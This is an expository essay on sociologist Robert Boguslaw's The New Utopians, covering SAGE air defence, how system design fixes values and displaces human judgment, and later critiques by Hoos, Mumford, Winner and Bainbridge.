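# Robert Boguslaw on how the design of automated systems fixes values and displaces human judgment

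## Boguslaw and The New Utopians

Robert Boguslaw was an American sociologist who studied the people who design large computer systems. He did research on teams and training at the System Development Corporation (SDC), a California company that trained crews and wrote software for North American air defence, and later taught sociology at Washington University in St. Louis. His best-known book is *The New Utopians: A Study of System Design and Social Change* (Prentice-Hall, 1965).

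Here, a system means the people, machines, programs and procedures that together perform a task. A system designer is anyone who decides what the system is for, what goes into it and how its parts behave, including engineers, programmers and the operations researchers who use mathematics to plan military and industrial operations. Boguslaw argued that system designers settle questions of value and power while believing that they are making technical choices. He said they treat people as components and prepare for the unexpected by writing instructions in advance. Much the same dispute has since arisen over artificial intelligence, about who states the values an AI system should act on and whether a person can still correct or stop it.

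### The System Development Corporation and SAGE

SDC grew out of two research programmes on opposite coasts of the United States. Baum (1981) gives the fullest account of both in *The System Builders*, a history that SDC itself published. Claude Baum had worked there since 1958, and his praise for the company needs some discounting, but he describes the early experiments in detail.

The Rand Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force had set up in Santa Monica, ran the western programme. In August 1950 the psychologist John Kennedy proposed that Rand study how groups working with machines behave under stress. The psychologists William Biel and Robert Chapman joined him, as did Allen Newell, a mathematician who later helped found AI research. Rand was short of space, so the team built a near-replica of the air defence radar station at Tacoma, Washington, at the back of a billiard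 hall. The crew saw aircraft as patterns of 1s and 8s on a roll of paper, which moved forward every thirty seconds to simulate a radar sweep. A typical exercise specified some eight hundred flights, and calculating their tracks took 1,500 hours and 80,000 punch cards.

The crew in the first experiments, in June 1952, were twenty-eight college students. They coped with the air attack however hard the experimenters made it, and did better than the Air Force professionals the researchers had watched in the field. The comparison was loose, since the professionals had been working at real stations and the students in a laboratory. Baum attributes the result to the training method. The whole team practised together often, against a realistic threat that gradually grew harder. The experimenters recorded what the crew did, gave them the results at once, and discussed the group's performance without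 criticising any individual. Air Force crews later improved even more, and some of them reported bad dreams about bombers that no interceptor could reach. During one exercise an officer slipped off a platform and broke his leg. The crew kept working, and the experimenters did not learn of the accident for ten minutes. The officer returned the next day in a cast, saying the others could not get along without him.

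In August 1953 the Air Force hired Rand to turn the experiment into a System Training Program for working radar stations, and in October 1954 the Air Force asked for it at 150 sites. Rand began to recruit psychologists in groups to run it. Boguslaw did research in this area, and in 1962 he and Elias Porter, a colleague at SDC, published a chapter on the functions and training of teams.

The eastern programme, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, began with the machine. Its engineers connected a large digital computer to radars around Boston and used it to track American bombers flying mock attacks. This work led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the Air Force began to build in the mid-1950s and spread across the United States and Canada.

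Before SAGE, air-defence crews passed reports by voice and plotted the tracks of aircraft by hand. SAGE's radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into tracks and drew the tracks on screens. Operators sat at consoles, each with a particular job. They judged whether an unknown aircraft was hostile and chose which interceptor or missile to send against it, often by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at a mark on the screen. The computer then calculated a course to the target and sent steering instructions to the interceptor. The system was called "semi-automatic" because the machine stored the data, did the arithmetic and passed most of the messages, while people decided whether aircraft were hostile and which weapons to use. But they based those decisions on what the program displayed and could choose only among the actions its programmers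 had provided for.

Estimates of SAGE's cost run from $4 billion to $12 billion. Baum gives $8 billion as the usual figure, when the whole American defence budget was $40 billion. The money paid for twenty-six sites, fifty-six computers at $30 million each and 25,000 telephone lines. SDC, which separated from Rand as a nonprofit company in 1956, wrote the software, and its programming for eight versions of SAGE cost about $150 million. The programs determined how everything else in the system behaved, but at roughly a fiftieth of the total cost, they could easily have seemed like a detail to a general or a congressman.

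The designers built SAGE to defend against bombers. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, American planners began to worry about missiles instead, which SAGE could not counter. Baum concedes that air defence may have been the least durable of the system's achievements. He rates its influence on later computing far higher, because it was the first system in which many people worked with a computer in real time.

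### Old and new utopians

A utopia is a plan for a whole society that its author presents as good. Thomas More gave the genre its name in 1516. Later writers mostly asked what kind of people a good society would need, or what institutions of property, work and government would produce them. Boguslaw thought the system designers of his day were planning on a comparable scale, though few of them would have agreed, and he called them the new utopians. He distinguished them from the earlier utopians by the material they planned with.

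McLuhan and Nevitt (1972) brought the central passage of this comparison to a wider public in *Ultima Laputa*, a part of their book *Take Today*. In the words they reproduce, the new utopians are "concerned with non-people and with people substitutes". They plan with computer hardware, system procedures, functional analysis and heuristics. Functional analysis means dividing a task into functions and only then deciding whether a person or a machine should perform each one. Heuristics are rules of thumb for problems that no exact procedure will solve. According to the passage, the solutions these designers look for tend increasingly to put fewer people inside their systems and to narrow the "scope of responsibility" those people have.

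The passage joins the loss of jobs with the loss of responsibility, but either can happen without the other. An employer can dismiss half the staff and leave the rest with more to decide, or keep everyone and take most of the decisions away. SAGE seems closer to the second case, because a direction centre still needed a roomful of operators, but each now controlled a smaller part of what happened. The loss of responsibility is more serious for Boguslaw's argument because it is harder to notice than the loss of jobs. A crew may stay at its consoles for years after the important choices have moved into the program.

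SDC's history fits the passage only partly. The System Training Program rested on the belief that crews could do far better than they were doing, and Baum records that the company carried the program over from the old radar stations to SAGE. A company that spends so much on training crews hardly regards them as something to get rid of. But SDC was training them to carry out a task that others had already defined, and it judged them by the performance of the whole. The passage also describes a trend, but as McLuhan and Nevitt give it, it includes no figures to show how strong the trend was.

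The contrast with the older utopias is also somewhat overstated. More laid down a six-hour working day for his citizens and told them what to wear, so the detailed planning of other people's conduct did not begin with computers. Some utopians also tried out their ideas on living people, as Robert Owen did after buying a settlement in Indiana in 1825. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a founder of general systems theory, overlooked such experiments when he borrowed Boguslaw's phrase. In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) wrote that the ideas of the classic utopians "remained between the covers of books", whereas the new utopians were already at work on a new world, "brave or otherwise". He was wrong about Owen but right about the difference in means, since no earlier utopian had an air force as a client.

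As the methods spread, it became harder to object that finding bombers was a limited task and that nobody at SDC had set out to plan a society. That objection would have been fair in 1955. In the systems approach, as von Bertalanffy describes it, a specialist is given an objective, compares ways of reaching it and picks the one that promises the most efficiency at the least cost. By the late 1960s, he reports, politicians wanted this done for air and water pollution, traffic, decaying cities and juvenile delinquency, and a Canadian premier had written the systems approach into his platform. In the later 1960s SDC also took on what Baum calls civil systems, including an identification and intelligence system for New York and programmes to train workers. There is far more to argue about in an objective such as "reduce delinquency" than in "intercept the bomber", beginning with what counts as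 delinquency, and a method that takes its objective as given leaves no room for that argument.

### Four approaches to design

Boguslaw did not think that all system designers work alike. He distinguished four approaches according to where the designer starts.

In the formalist approach, the designer starts from a model that lists the conditions the system will meet, the states it can be in and the result of each possible action, and derives the operating rules from it. A formalist planning an air defence would list the kinds of raid an enemy could mount and fix a response to each, so the quality of the rules would depend on the quality of the list.

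A designer who follows the heuristic approach works without a complete model and gives the system principles meant to guide its action even in circumstances that nobody has described. One such principle would be "Treat a fast, unidentified aircraft as hostile until someone identifies it." This covers aircraft that nobody anticipated, but the system will treat some friendly aircraft as hostile.

The operating unit approach begins with the components. The designer selects or shapes people and machines until each performs in a known way, then assembles the system from them. A unit is defined by its function, so anything that performs the same function can replace it, although the officer with the broken leg clearly did not see himself as replaceable.

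In ad hoc design, the designer starts from the existing arrangements and changes them as problems and opportunities appear, without committing in advance to a model, a set of principles or a stock of units. The air defence that preceded SAGE, a patchwork of radar stations with volunteer observers filling the gaps, seems to have grown this way.

The classification concerns habits of design more than kinds of equipment. A government office with a thick rulebook and no computer can be a formalist system. Large projects usually mix the approaches. SAGE's programs, for example, presupposed a model of an air attack, while its training staff treated the crews as units whose performance they could raise. The approaches also fail in different ways. A formalist system fails when an event occurs that its model omits, whereas ad hoc design can drift for years without anyone having decided where it should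 go.

### Later work and first readers

After *The New Utopians*, Boguslaw turned to the position of social scientists who work for the state. His essay "Ethics and the Social Scientist" appeared in *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot*, edited by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz. Camelot was a US Army-funded research project on the causes of revolt in other countries and what governments could do to prevent it. The Defense Department cancelled it in 1965 after an outcry in Chile. Boguslaw had himself done research for a military contractor. His essay is in the book's part on the academic response, with pieces by the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins and the sociologist Herbert Blumer, according to the 1974 edition's table of contents as copied in *Project Camelot* (Gessler, 1995). He returned to system design with *Systems analysis and social planning* (1982), whose subtitle, *Human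 Problems of Post-Industrial Society*, emphasizes civilian life.

*The New Utopians* soon drew attention from both operations researchers and sociologists. Maynard Shelly reviewed it the year it came out, in a two-page notice also titled *The New Utopians* (1965), in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*. The journal was for operations researchers, who were among the people Boguslaw was writing about. A list of winners of the *C. Wright Mills Award*, given by the Society for the Study of Social Problems, includes the book for 1965. The award dates from 1964, according to Wilds (2023) in *Latest SSSP News*, so Boguslaw's was the second book to win. The award is named after a sociologist who wrote about the concentration of power in America. Its other winners in those years were studies of delinquents, policemen and men on street corners. A book about computer systems was an unusual choice,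 which suggests that the judges already saw system design as a social problem.

A similar idea appeared in *Partisan Review*, where Seligman (1966) described "a new breed of utopians", made up of scientists, systems men and computer experts, who unlike the "gentle dreamers of the past" were close to getting what they wanted. He was discussing a book by the socialist writer Michael Harrington and did not mention Boguslaw in the passage, so it is not evidence of influence. Seligman thought human beings might be saved by their notorious unreliability, because these designers wanted reliability above all.

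Von Bertalanffy's use of the phrase matters more because it came from inside the systems movement. He was promoting a general science of systems, yet he warned in his foreword that systems engineering could become one more technique for fitting people into what the historian Lewis Mumford had called the "megamachine". McLuhan and Nevitt were less measured. They printed Boguslaw's words under a heading about men as "faceless tentacles of computers". The heading's first words, "Ultima Laputa", refer to the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels*, where the rulers are so absorbed in mathematics that servants have to tap them on the ear to make them listen.

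## How design choices fix values and distribute power

As governor of California, Edmund Brown suggested that the know-how that would put a man on the moon would also help Dad get to work on time. The sociologist Ida Hoos (1967) repeated the remark to a meeting of the American Astronautical Society in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*. Boguslaw's argument begins with wishes like this one. The customer's aim is usually sincere, but a designer must make it far more exact before anyone can build a system from it, and some people gain while others lose at each step of that process.

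### From a vague aim to a fixed system

To carry out the governor's wish, a designer might start by measuring the average time of a car journey to work. That is a fair reading of the wish, though it leaves out people who take the bus. The designer also chooses which data to collect. If the survey counts vehicles, a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a car with one. The designer then decides which actions the plan may consider. If it may only consider widening or extending roads, it cannot include staggered office hours, however well they might work. Finally, the plan needs priorities, such as how many minutes of driving an acre of parkland is worth. Hoos found that transport planning came down to such questions as how much recreation land people would give up for roads and whether they would accept anything other than one man to a car.

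None of these steps is unreasonable on its own, but together they favour drivers over bus passengers, without anyone having had to argue against bus passengers. The choices also become harder to see once the system is running. The minutes saved appear in the annual report as a finding, while the decision to count vehicles probably does not appear at all. Anyone who wanted to reopen that decision would have to pay for a new survey, rewrite the programs, retrain the staff, and explain why this year's figures are not comparable with last year's.

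In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) explained how design choices become fixed. People have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technique. Their choices then become embedded in equipment, investment and habit, and the original flexibility is gone for all practical purposes. Winner therefore compared new technologies to laws and to the founding of states, and thought they deserved the same careful attention. The comparison is slightly generous to technology, because designers, unlike most legislators, may not realize they are setting rules.

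### An illustration: when to sound an alarm

A simple example, not Boguslaw's, separates the value judgement from the technical work in choosing a single setting. Suppose a warning system estimates the probability, p, that an aircraft is a threat. The designer must decide how high p must be before the alarm sounds. A false alarm does harm, C(false alarm), by sending up interceptors needlessly and wearing out the crews. A missed threat does a different amount of harm, C(miss).

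If the alarm sounds, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), because an alarm does harm only when there is no threat. If the system stays silent, the expected harm is p × C(miss). Sounding the alarm is the better choice when silence would do more harm, which works out as:

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If the designer counts a miss as 9 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. At 99 times worse, it is 1%.

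The two settings produce very different results. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 aircraft a 5% chance of being a threat, and the ratings are accurate, so fifty are real threats. With a threshold of 10%, the system never sounds the alarm and misses all fifty. With a threshold of 1%, it sounds the alarm for every aircraft, and 950 of the alarms are false. The radar and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A programmer who types in 5% because it is a round number has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a miss is nineteen times as bad.

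The example also limits Boguslaw's claim. The estimate of p is a matter of fact, and a better radar will improve it whatever anyone's values are, so technical work is not purely political. A careful designer could let the customer set the ratio of harms and do only the arithmetic. But a general who is asked how many false alarms are as bad as one lost city may well prefer not to answer, and then the designer has to choose a number. The formula also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it, whether pilots and crews harmed by false alarms or people bombed after a miss.

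### Power without orders

Boguslaw concluded that designers can hold power without giving orders or having the means to enforce them, which is how people usually recognise power. Whoever decides which differences between cases a system will register, and which actions it will accept, limits what everyone else in it can do. A SAGE operator who thought an aircraft called for a response that the program did not offer had no order to disobey, but he had no way to make that response. A welfare clerk whose form has no box for an applicant's actual trouble is in much the same position. Such limits are also harder to protest than orders, because nobody seems to be responsible for them.

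Boguslaw rejected the belief that people can solve social problems the way engineers solve physical ones. He may also have had in mind sociologists such as Daniel Bell, who had written of the "end of ideology", meaning that the great political quarrels were over. If everyone agrees about ends, only the choice of means is left, and an expert is the right person to make it. In Boguslaw's account, people still disagreed about ends, but designers were now settling those disagreements in places where few others would think to look.

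Some of the best-known systems analysts, however, did not believe that their objectives were given in advance. Hoos cites Charles Hitch of the Rand Corporation, whom admirers called the father of the method. Hitch wrote that Rand had never undertaken a major system study for which it could define satisfactory objectives at the start, and he saw finding out what the objectives should be as the purpose of the work. Another Rand analyst, E. S. Quade, warned his colleagues against becoming more interested in the model than in the real world. Boguslaw's charge that designers mistake questions of value for technical ones therefore does not fit the leaders of the field very well, though it may better fit the engineers who applied the method.

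### Aerospace engineers in California

In the mid-1960s California hired aerospace companies to apply systems analysis to crime, waste management, mass transport and information handling, and later to welfare. The crime study was to take six months and the welfare study nine. Hoos, who worked at the University of California's Space Sciences Laboratory with support from NASA, followed the work of engineers from Aerojet-General, Lockheed, North American Aviation and Space-General.

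She saw them make the kind of choice Boguslaw described. An analyst comparing costs with benefits had to decide whose costs and benefits to count, and no accounting rule could settle that. The analyst could also bias a study through the choice of alternatives, variables and goal. Some teams were poorly equipped to notice these choices. In a team of five, Hoos writes, one man might be the project leader and another the "demography specialist", with an undergraduate minor at best. Such people "mistook their own ignorance for objectivity". They consulted experts, but their final reports seldom reflected the advice, and many of their recommendations were common sense that owed nothing to the analysis. At least one engineer on the crime study saw the difficulty. He told her that people would have to put a price on their values and fight to have them included in the system, because otherwise they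 would be left out.

The officials who received the reports often could not follow the mathematics and did not like to ask. Hoos reports that GIGO, long the programmers' acronym for "garbage in, garbage out", now stood for "garbage in, gospel out".

Hoos also took from *The New Utopians* a test for the complete model that a formalist design needs. The designer must be sure that "the range of situations in which action can occur has been accurately predicted", that the system's states have been too, and that mathematical techniques exist to solve the model. Hoos thought missile designers could pass this test but social planners could not, because too much of what matters in social life is hard to measure or even define.

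Hoos's evidence supports Boguslaw on how designers' choices enter a study and how mathematics protects them from challenge. It is weaker on how common this was, because she gives no counts, calls any conclusions premature and is openly irritated. The studies also varied in quality. Those on waste management and transport had more to work with, and some of their engineers knew the field. Most importantly, Hoos observed studies, and the systems they recommended might never be built, so California offers little evidence on whether design choices become hard to change once a system is running.

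The officials had power too. Hoos describes how a shrewd official could use a study to get around opponents, or to avoid being accused of inaction while leaving the problem unsolved. An official who disliked the results could hand them to his own task force and treat them as secret, which left the engineer with little power.

### Managers, designers and clerks in six organisations

Enid Mumford, a sociologist at Manchester Business School, studied systems that organisations had actually built. In *Values, Technology and Work* (1978), she compared six large computer systems for office work, three in government departments, two in industrial firms and one in an international bank. Three of the six organisations had made staff job satisfaction an explicit design goal, while the others had set only business and technical goals.

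Mumford compared thirteen managers and system designers in the first group with eleven in the second, using three questions about whether they preferred tightly defined jobs with little discretion or flexible ones in which people largely manage themselves. In the second group, nobody favored flexible jobs on two of the questions, and very few did on the third. In the first group, a majority favored them on two of the questions. All three differences between the groups were statistically significant at the 5% level.

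All three organisations with job satisfaction goals set up self-managing groups of clerks. The other three did not use the new system to remove routine work, and in one government department the computer added a good deal more of it. According to Mumford, the design teams in these three organisations neglected job satisfaction because they thought it was the responsibility of the line manager or the local office, and because they saw the clerks as compliant and unlikely to protest.

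Mumford's comparison is better evidence than Hoos's that values affect what people build, but its sample of twenty-four people is small, and it cannot establish whether the values came first. Managers who believed in flexible work may have set the goal, or they may have come to speak well of flexible work after their organisation adopted it. Mumford also helped the designers in one firm work out their alternatives, so she was not a detached observer.

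In that firm, the designers proposed a plan for more interesting jobs, but the clerks had learned enough from the consultations to reject it and substitute their own. In the bank, a representative group of clerks took complete charge of organising the work. Design choices do close off other people's options, but in both cases the clerks took part while those options were still open, so the designers did not settle everything in advance.

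The strongest influence across the six organisations was the wish to cut costs and improve efficiency, which is more a manager's concern than a programmer's. Technical goals did not dominate in any of them. All six achieved every goal they had announced. Mumford suspected that people who will be judged by results do not announce goals they might miss.

### Moses's bridges

Winner extended the argument from procedures and programs to physical objects. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and held that a machine or a road can settle them. His most famous example is the work of Robert Moses, who for decades directed the building of roads, parks and bridges around New York. Some two hundred overpasses cross the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography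 of Moses, Winner argued that Moses ordered low bridges to keep buses off the parkways. This would make it harder for poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, to reach his new park at Jones Beach, and the bridges would continue to have this effect long after his death.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found the evidence thin for Winner's account of Moses's bridges, which would otherwise be an almost perfect case of power without orders. Caro's account of the motive rested on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and told Caro about it nearly half a century after Moses began building. Parkways across the United States barred buses and lorries in any case, with apparently a single exception near Washington, and there were other roads to the beaches.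 Joerges still thought Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", and nobody disputes that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. When Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered the article, Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, replied that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account, although his own abstract had called the story "counterfactual".

If Joerges is right, a rule kept the buses out, and the bridges only made the rule harder to repeal. That still somewhat supports Boguslaw's argument, because a parks commissioner can change a rule quickly, while raising two hundred bridges takes years and a great deal of money. The bridges would no longer be an example of malicious design, but Boguslaw's argument never depended on malice, since the designers he describes mean no harm.

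Winner's example of the tomato harvester is therefore more useful. Researchers at the University of California began developing the machine in the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000 and saved five to seven dollars per ton of tomatoes, so it suited only large growers. California had about four thousand tomato growers in the early 1960s and about six hundred in 1973, though total production rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers did not want to concentrate the industry. The developers had set out to build a machine that could pick tomatoes, and they succeeded.

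### Whose power is it?

Designers work for managers and officials, who decide whether to have a system at all, pay for it, and can refuse it. One could reasonably argue that these managers and officials hold the power, and that Boguslaw was wrong to attribute it to designers.

One of Winner's own examples supports this objection well. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and after three years he abandoned them. By then unskilled men working the machines had replaced the skilled moulders who had organised a union, and the union was finished. The machines did distribute power, but the engineers who designed them had little to do with it. More generally, a designer can plan for an army of people who all follow the procedure only because the customer can make them follow it.

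Winner (1977) had taken a harsher view of Boguslaw in *Autonomous Technology*, three years before his essay on artifacts. He called *The New Utopians* a "panegyric" to the systems analysts disguised as a warning about them. He thought readers remember its hint of a new power and forget its moral worries. This seems unfair to a book that won an award named after C. Wright Mills, but Winner had a point about its effect, because warning the public that programmers are quietly running the world also flatters the programmers. Winner also argued that using a technology at all matters far more than how one uses it. If so, the customer has often made the decisive choice before the designer starts work.

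Boguslaw could reply that "designer," in his broad sense, includes the general who sets the objective. But this makes it nearly true by definition that designers hold power, and leaves open how much of that power belongs to the engineers and programmers. The passage that McLuhan and Nevitt reprinted cannot settle this, because it leaves out whoever commissioned the work. Mumford's figures cannot settle it either, because she grouped managers and designers together.

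Winner answered in 1980 that the objection proves too much, because taken literally it implies that nothing about a machine matters once one has found the people in power behind it. He mentions the historian David Noble, who was studying two ways of automating machine tools. In one, the machine records and repeats a skilled machinist's movements; in the other, it follows a program that someone can write away from the shop floor. The components were much alike, but the choice between them affected how much control workers kept over their work. Managers may have made that choice, but only from designs that somebody had thought of.

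Research on computing in organisations supports a similar compromise. In *Social Analyses of Computing*, Rob Kling (1980) reviewed empirical studies according to the theories behind them. Some researchers assumed that an organisation has agreed goals and that computers help it reach them. Others started from groups with conflicting interests and asked which of them a system served. In the second view, designers are another interest group, usually allied with managers but sometimes at odds with them. In *The Web of Computing*, Kling and Scacchi (1982) criticised most accounts of computing's effects for relying on a highly simplified picture of both computing and social life. They wrote that systems evolve as people fit them to their own circumstances, which suggests that early choices are seldom as final as Boguslaw and Winner feared.

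Designers' power also depends on how much everyone else knows. Mumford recalled that ten years before her study, a firm's computer specialists would commonly design a system by themselves and then "sell" it to the managers, because people thought managers knew too little about computers to contribute. By the late 1970s managers had gained experience and sat on the committees, and the specialists had lost their monopoly of knowledge. The objection that managers hold the real power was therefore much stronger in 1978 than in 1965, when Boguslaw published his book. The change did less for the clerks, who had a real say only in some of the organisations that had made job satisfaction a goal.

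## People as operating units and situations nobody foresaw

Clerks who had no say in a system's design still had to work in it, and its designers needed to know how they would behave. People are less predictable than a motor, whose behavior an engineer can look up. Boguslaw's operating unit approach is largely an account of how designers try to make people more predictable.

### From a list of functions to a trained crew

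The approach has four steps. For an air defence centre, for example, the designer first lists the functions the centre must perform, such as detecting an aircraft, tracking it, identifying it and guiding an interceptor to it. The designer then sets a performance standard for each function. Identification might have to take no more than two minutes, with at most one mistake in a hundred.

Next, the designer assigns each function to a person or a machine. Engineers often did this with a "Fitts list", named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, which sets out what people do better and what machines do better. The designer can order a machine that meets the specification, but has to bring people up to it as a last step. This means selecting operators by testing them, training them, writing a procedure for them, and arranging pay and promotion so that they have a reason to follow it. The designer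 keeps making adjustments until operators reliably respond to the same signal in the same way.

People become interchangeable because the specification covers only performance. An experienced operator may know which airline always runs late on Fridays, but none of the listed functions require that knowledge, and it is lost when the operator leaves.

Initiative becomes a fault because the other parts of the system depend on the operator following the procedure, so even a good departure from it can cause trouble further along. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) quotes Frederick Winslow Taylor, whose "scientific management" had divided factory work into small, timed tasks. Taylor wrote that any improvement a workman makes on his instructions is "fatal to success". Mike Cooley, who worked for the Greater London Enterprise Board, thought that computers were spreading Taylor's attitude from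 the workshop to the design office. He complained that designers were trying to exclude human intelligence as "a form of systems disturbance".

It makes sense to want predictable people when every one of them must succeed. Suppose an interception works only if five operators each do their part correctly. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 59% of the time. Training each operator to be right 99% of the time raises that to 95%. But some tasks, such as noticing that something is odd, need only one person to succeed. If each of five operators has a 30% chance of noticing, and they look at the screen in different ways, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If training has taught all five to look for exactly the same things, the chance may be little better than 30%.

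*Team Dimensions* (Nieva, Fleishman and Rieck, 1985), a review of team research for the US Army, describes an experiment that fits the first half of this reasoning. Frank and Anderson gave groups of two, three, five and eight people instructions under which a task required either any one member or every member to succeed. Larger groups did better when one success was enough and worse when everyone had to succeed. The experiment varied group size but not training, so it doesn't show how much standard training reduces a crew's chance of noticing something odd.

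Designers seldom apply the operating-unit approach to themselves. In *Forces of Production*, Noble imagines an engineer who builds a machine for a friend's birthday and tells her proudly that an idiot could run it. She is offended, but a manufacturer would have been delighted. Noble argues that engineers work almost entirely with the people who give orders and seldom meet those who receive them, so they come to use "human error" to mean "all judgment and decisions made by those without power". That is too sweeping, since an operator who misreads a bomber's height has made an error by anyone's standard. Noble's point about engineers' distance from the people who receive orders is more convincing, although an imagined example is weak evidence for it. SAGE also complicates his picture. By his own account, it employed most of the country's programmers and pioneered the division of labour among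 them, so some of the people who wrote its procedures were operating units themselves.

A designer can also specify the human part of a system without trying to control it. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, who studied the organisation of work at mechanised coal faces, thought that advanced technology increased the need to specify human factors and design them into the system. They cited missile and electronics projects where this was already happening. But they wanted to find out how to make the best use of people, not how to make them behave like parts. Their principles for full mechanisation were partly a forecast, since they had not seen a fully mechanised coal face.

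### "Human materials"

Boguslaw called people seen in this way "human materials", and later critics of automation quoted him. He was probably speaking in the designer's voice, though the phrase can sound like a recommendation when read alone. In the comparison of old and new utopians that McLuhan and Nevitt reprinted, he calls the designers "they" and describes their solutions from the outside. He also objects in the book to treating people as components, so it would be strange for him to recommend it in earnest.

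Readers can easily miss this kind of irony, especially if they meet the phrase in someone else's book. Boguslaw had worked at SDC and knew the language of system design well, which must have made his imitation convincing. Langdon Winner complained that Boguslaw's book was really a tribute to the systems analysts, which suggests that even a careful reader could struggle to tell what Boguslaw thought of them.

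Von Bertalanffy used Boguslaw's term for the designers but attributed the low opinion of people to the engineers themselves. For them, he wrote, the "human element" was the unreliable component of their creations. They could replace it with computers and self-regulating machinery or make it as reliable as possible, which meant "mechanized, conformist, controlled and standardized". In harsher words, he wrote that the person in the big system became "a moron, button-pusher or learned idiot", the last being someone highly trained in one narrow speciality.

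Von Bertalanffy offered no study of actual workers to support this. But his two remedies match the last two steps of the operating unit approach, in which the designer either gives the function to a machine or trains a person to perform it like one. They leave out the possibility that a person's unpredictability is sometimes useful. Cooley argued that it often is, because people's ability to handle uncertainty makes a system more robust. Whether he was right depends on the kind of situation the system has to handle.

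### Established and emergent situations

Boguslaw and Elias Porter distinguished two kinds of situation in their 1962 chapter on teams. In an established situation, a planner can specify in advance the relevant conditions, the states the system can be in and the results of the available actions. In an emergent situation, the planner cannot specify some or all of these. Ida Hoos took her test for a formalist design from *The New Utopians*, and its requirements are much the same as those for an established situation.

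The same crew with the same equipment can meet both kinds in one week. Suppose an air defence centre holds airlines' flight plans. Its program classifies an aircraft as friendly if it crosses the coast within five minutes and twenty miles of its plan (the figures are invented). Any other aircraft is classified as unknown, and the centre sends an interceptor to look at it.

On an ordinary night, an airliner crosses the coast eight minutes late. The designer expected late airliners, the flight plans are up to date, and the interceptors are ready. Everyone knows that if an interceptor is sent, its pilot will read the airliner's markings and go home. This is an established situation, and the rule handles it about as well as a person could, and probably faster.

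On another night, thunderstorms force twelve airliners off their routes and cut the telephone line that would have brought their revised flight plans. The program still uses the old plans, so it shows twelve unknown aircraft approaching at once. Nobody had foreseen a storm that both diverts aircraft and blocks news of the change. Nobody had worked out, either, what would happen if the centre sent all six of its interceptors into a thunderstorm and had none left for a real raid.

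An operator might see that all twelve tracks bend around the same patch of sky, remember hearing thunder on the way to work, and guess that a storm was the cause, but the program has no input for that kind of information.

A rule written in advance can distinguish only the cases its author could describe. If a designer automates the response to a storm, the decision still depends on human judgement, but the designer made it years earlier, in an office, without knowing about that storm. The designer's guess replaces the judgement of an operator who is there. This is Boguslaw's strongest argument against writing every instruction in advance, and it holds even if the designer is careful and the operator has only ordinary skill.

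A catch-all clause such as "anything else counts as unknown" covers every case, but it gives the same answer for the diverted airliners as for a bomber. Afterwards the designer can add weather reports to the program, which will make the next storm of this kind an established situation. Many systems improve in this way, but someone has to handle the first storm without the fix.

Jay Forrester, the engineer who directed work on the computer that SAGE's was based on, had more confidence in models. According to Noble, Forrester said that people reasoning in their heads could not anticipate how the parts of a system would interact, and that computer models "totally eliminated" this uncertainty. A computer can work out what a model implies far more reliably than a person can, but the uncertainty in the example comes from what the model leaves out, and faster calculation does not reduce it.

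Later work for the Army shows how hard it is to write a specification for adapting to the unexpected. Nieva and colleagues judged that how much teamwork a task needs depends largely on two features, the members' dependence on one another and "task emergence". They also proposed four groups of team functions, including one for adaptation, meaning the adjustments members make to one another as they work. Shiflett, Eisner and colleagues (1985), in *The Definition and Measurement of Small Military Unit Team Functions*, tried out the list on mortar squads, infantry squads and platoons building floating bridges. They had trouble identifying the functions and telling them apart, and their revised list has no separate category for adaptation. In a small laboratory study, people with brief training could rate videotapes of the squads consistently on four of the revised functions, though some raters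 tended to report functions that were not there. The squads may have adapted very well, but a designer who must state a measurable performance for every function will find speed much easier to specify than adaptation.

### Operators who only watch

People can fail in new situations too. An operator who dismisses twelve tracks as a thunderstorm will be badly wrong if an enemy is using a storm to hide an attack. A designer, who has time to think and can consult others, may well write a better rule than a frightened operator can invent in two minutes.

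*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives this objection considerable weight. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She reviewed other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but are less effective when they are. For failures that develop within seconds, as in certain nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

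Bainbridge's main argument, however, is that automation itself causes much of the operator's weakness. A designer who distrusts operators automates whatever he can and leaves them the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that they don't practice while monitoring it. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, and the task then requires more skill than normal operation.

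Knowledge fades as well, and new operators may never acquire it, because people learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must suddenly take over from a machine does not have that time.

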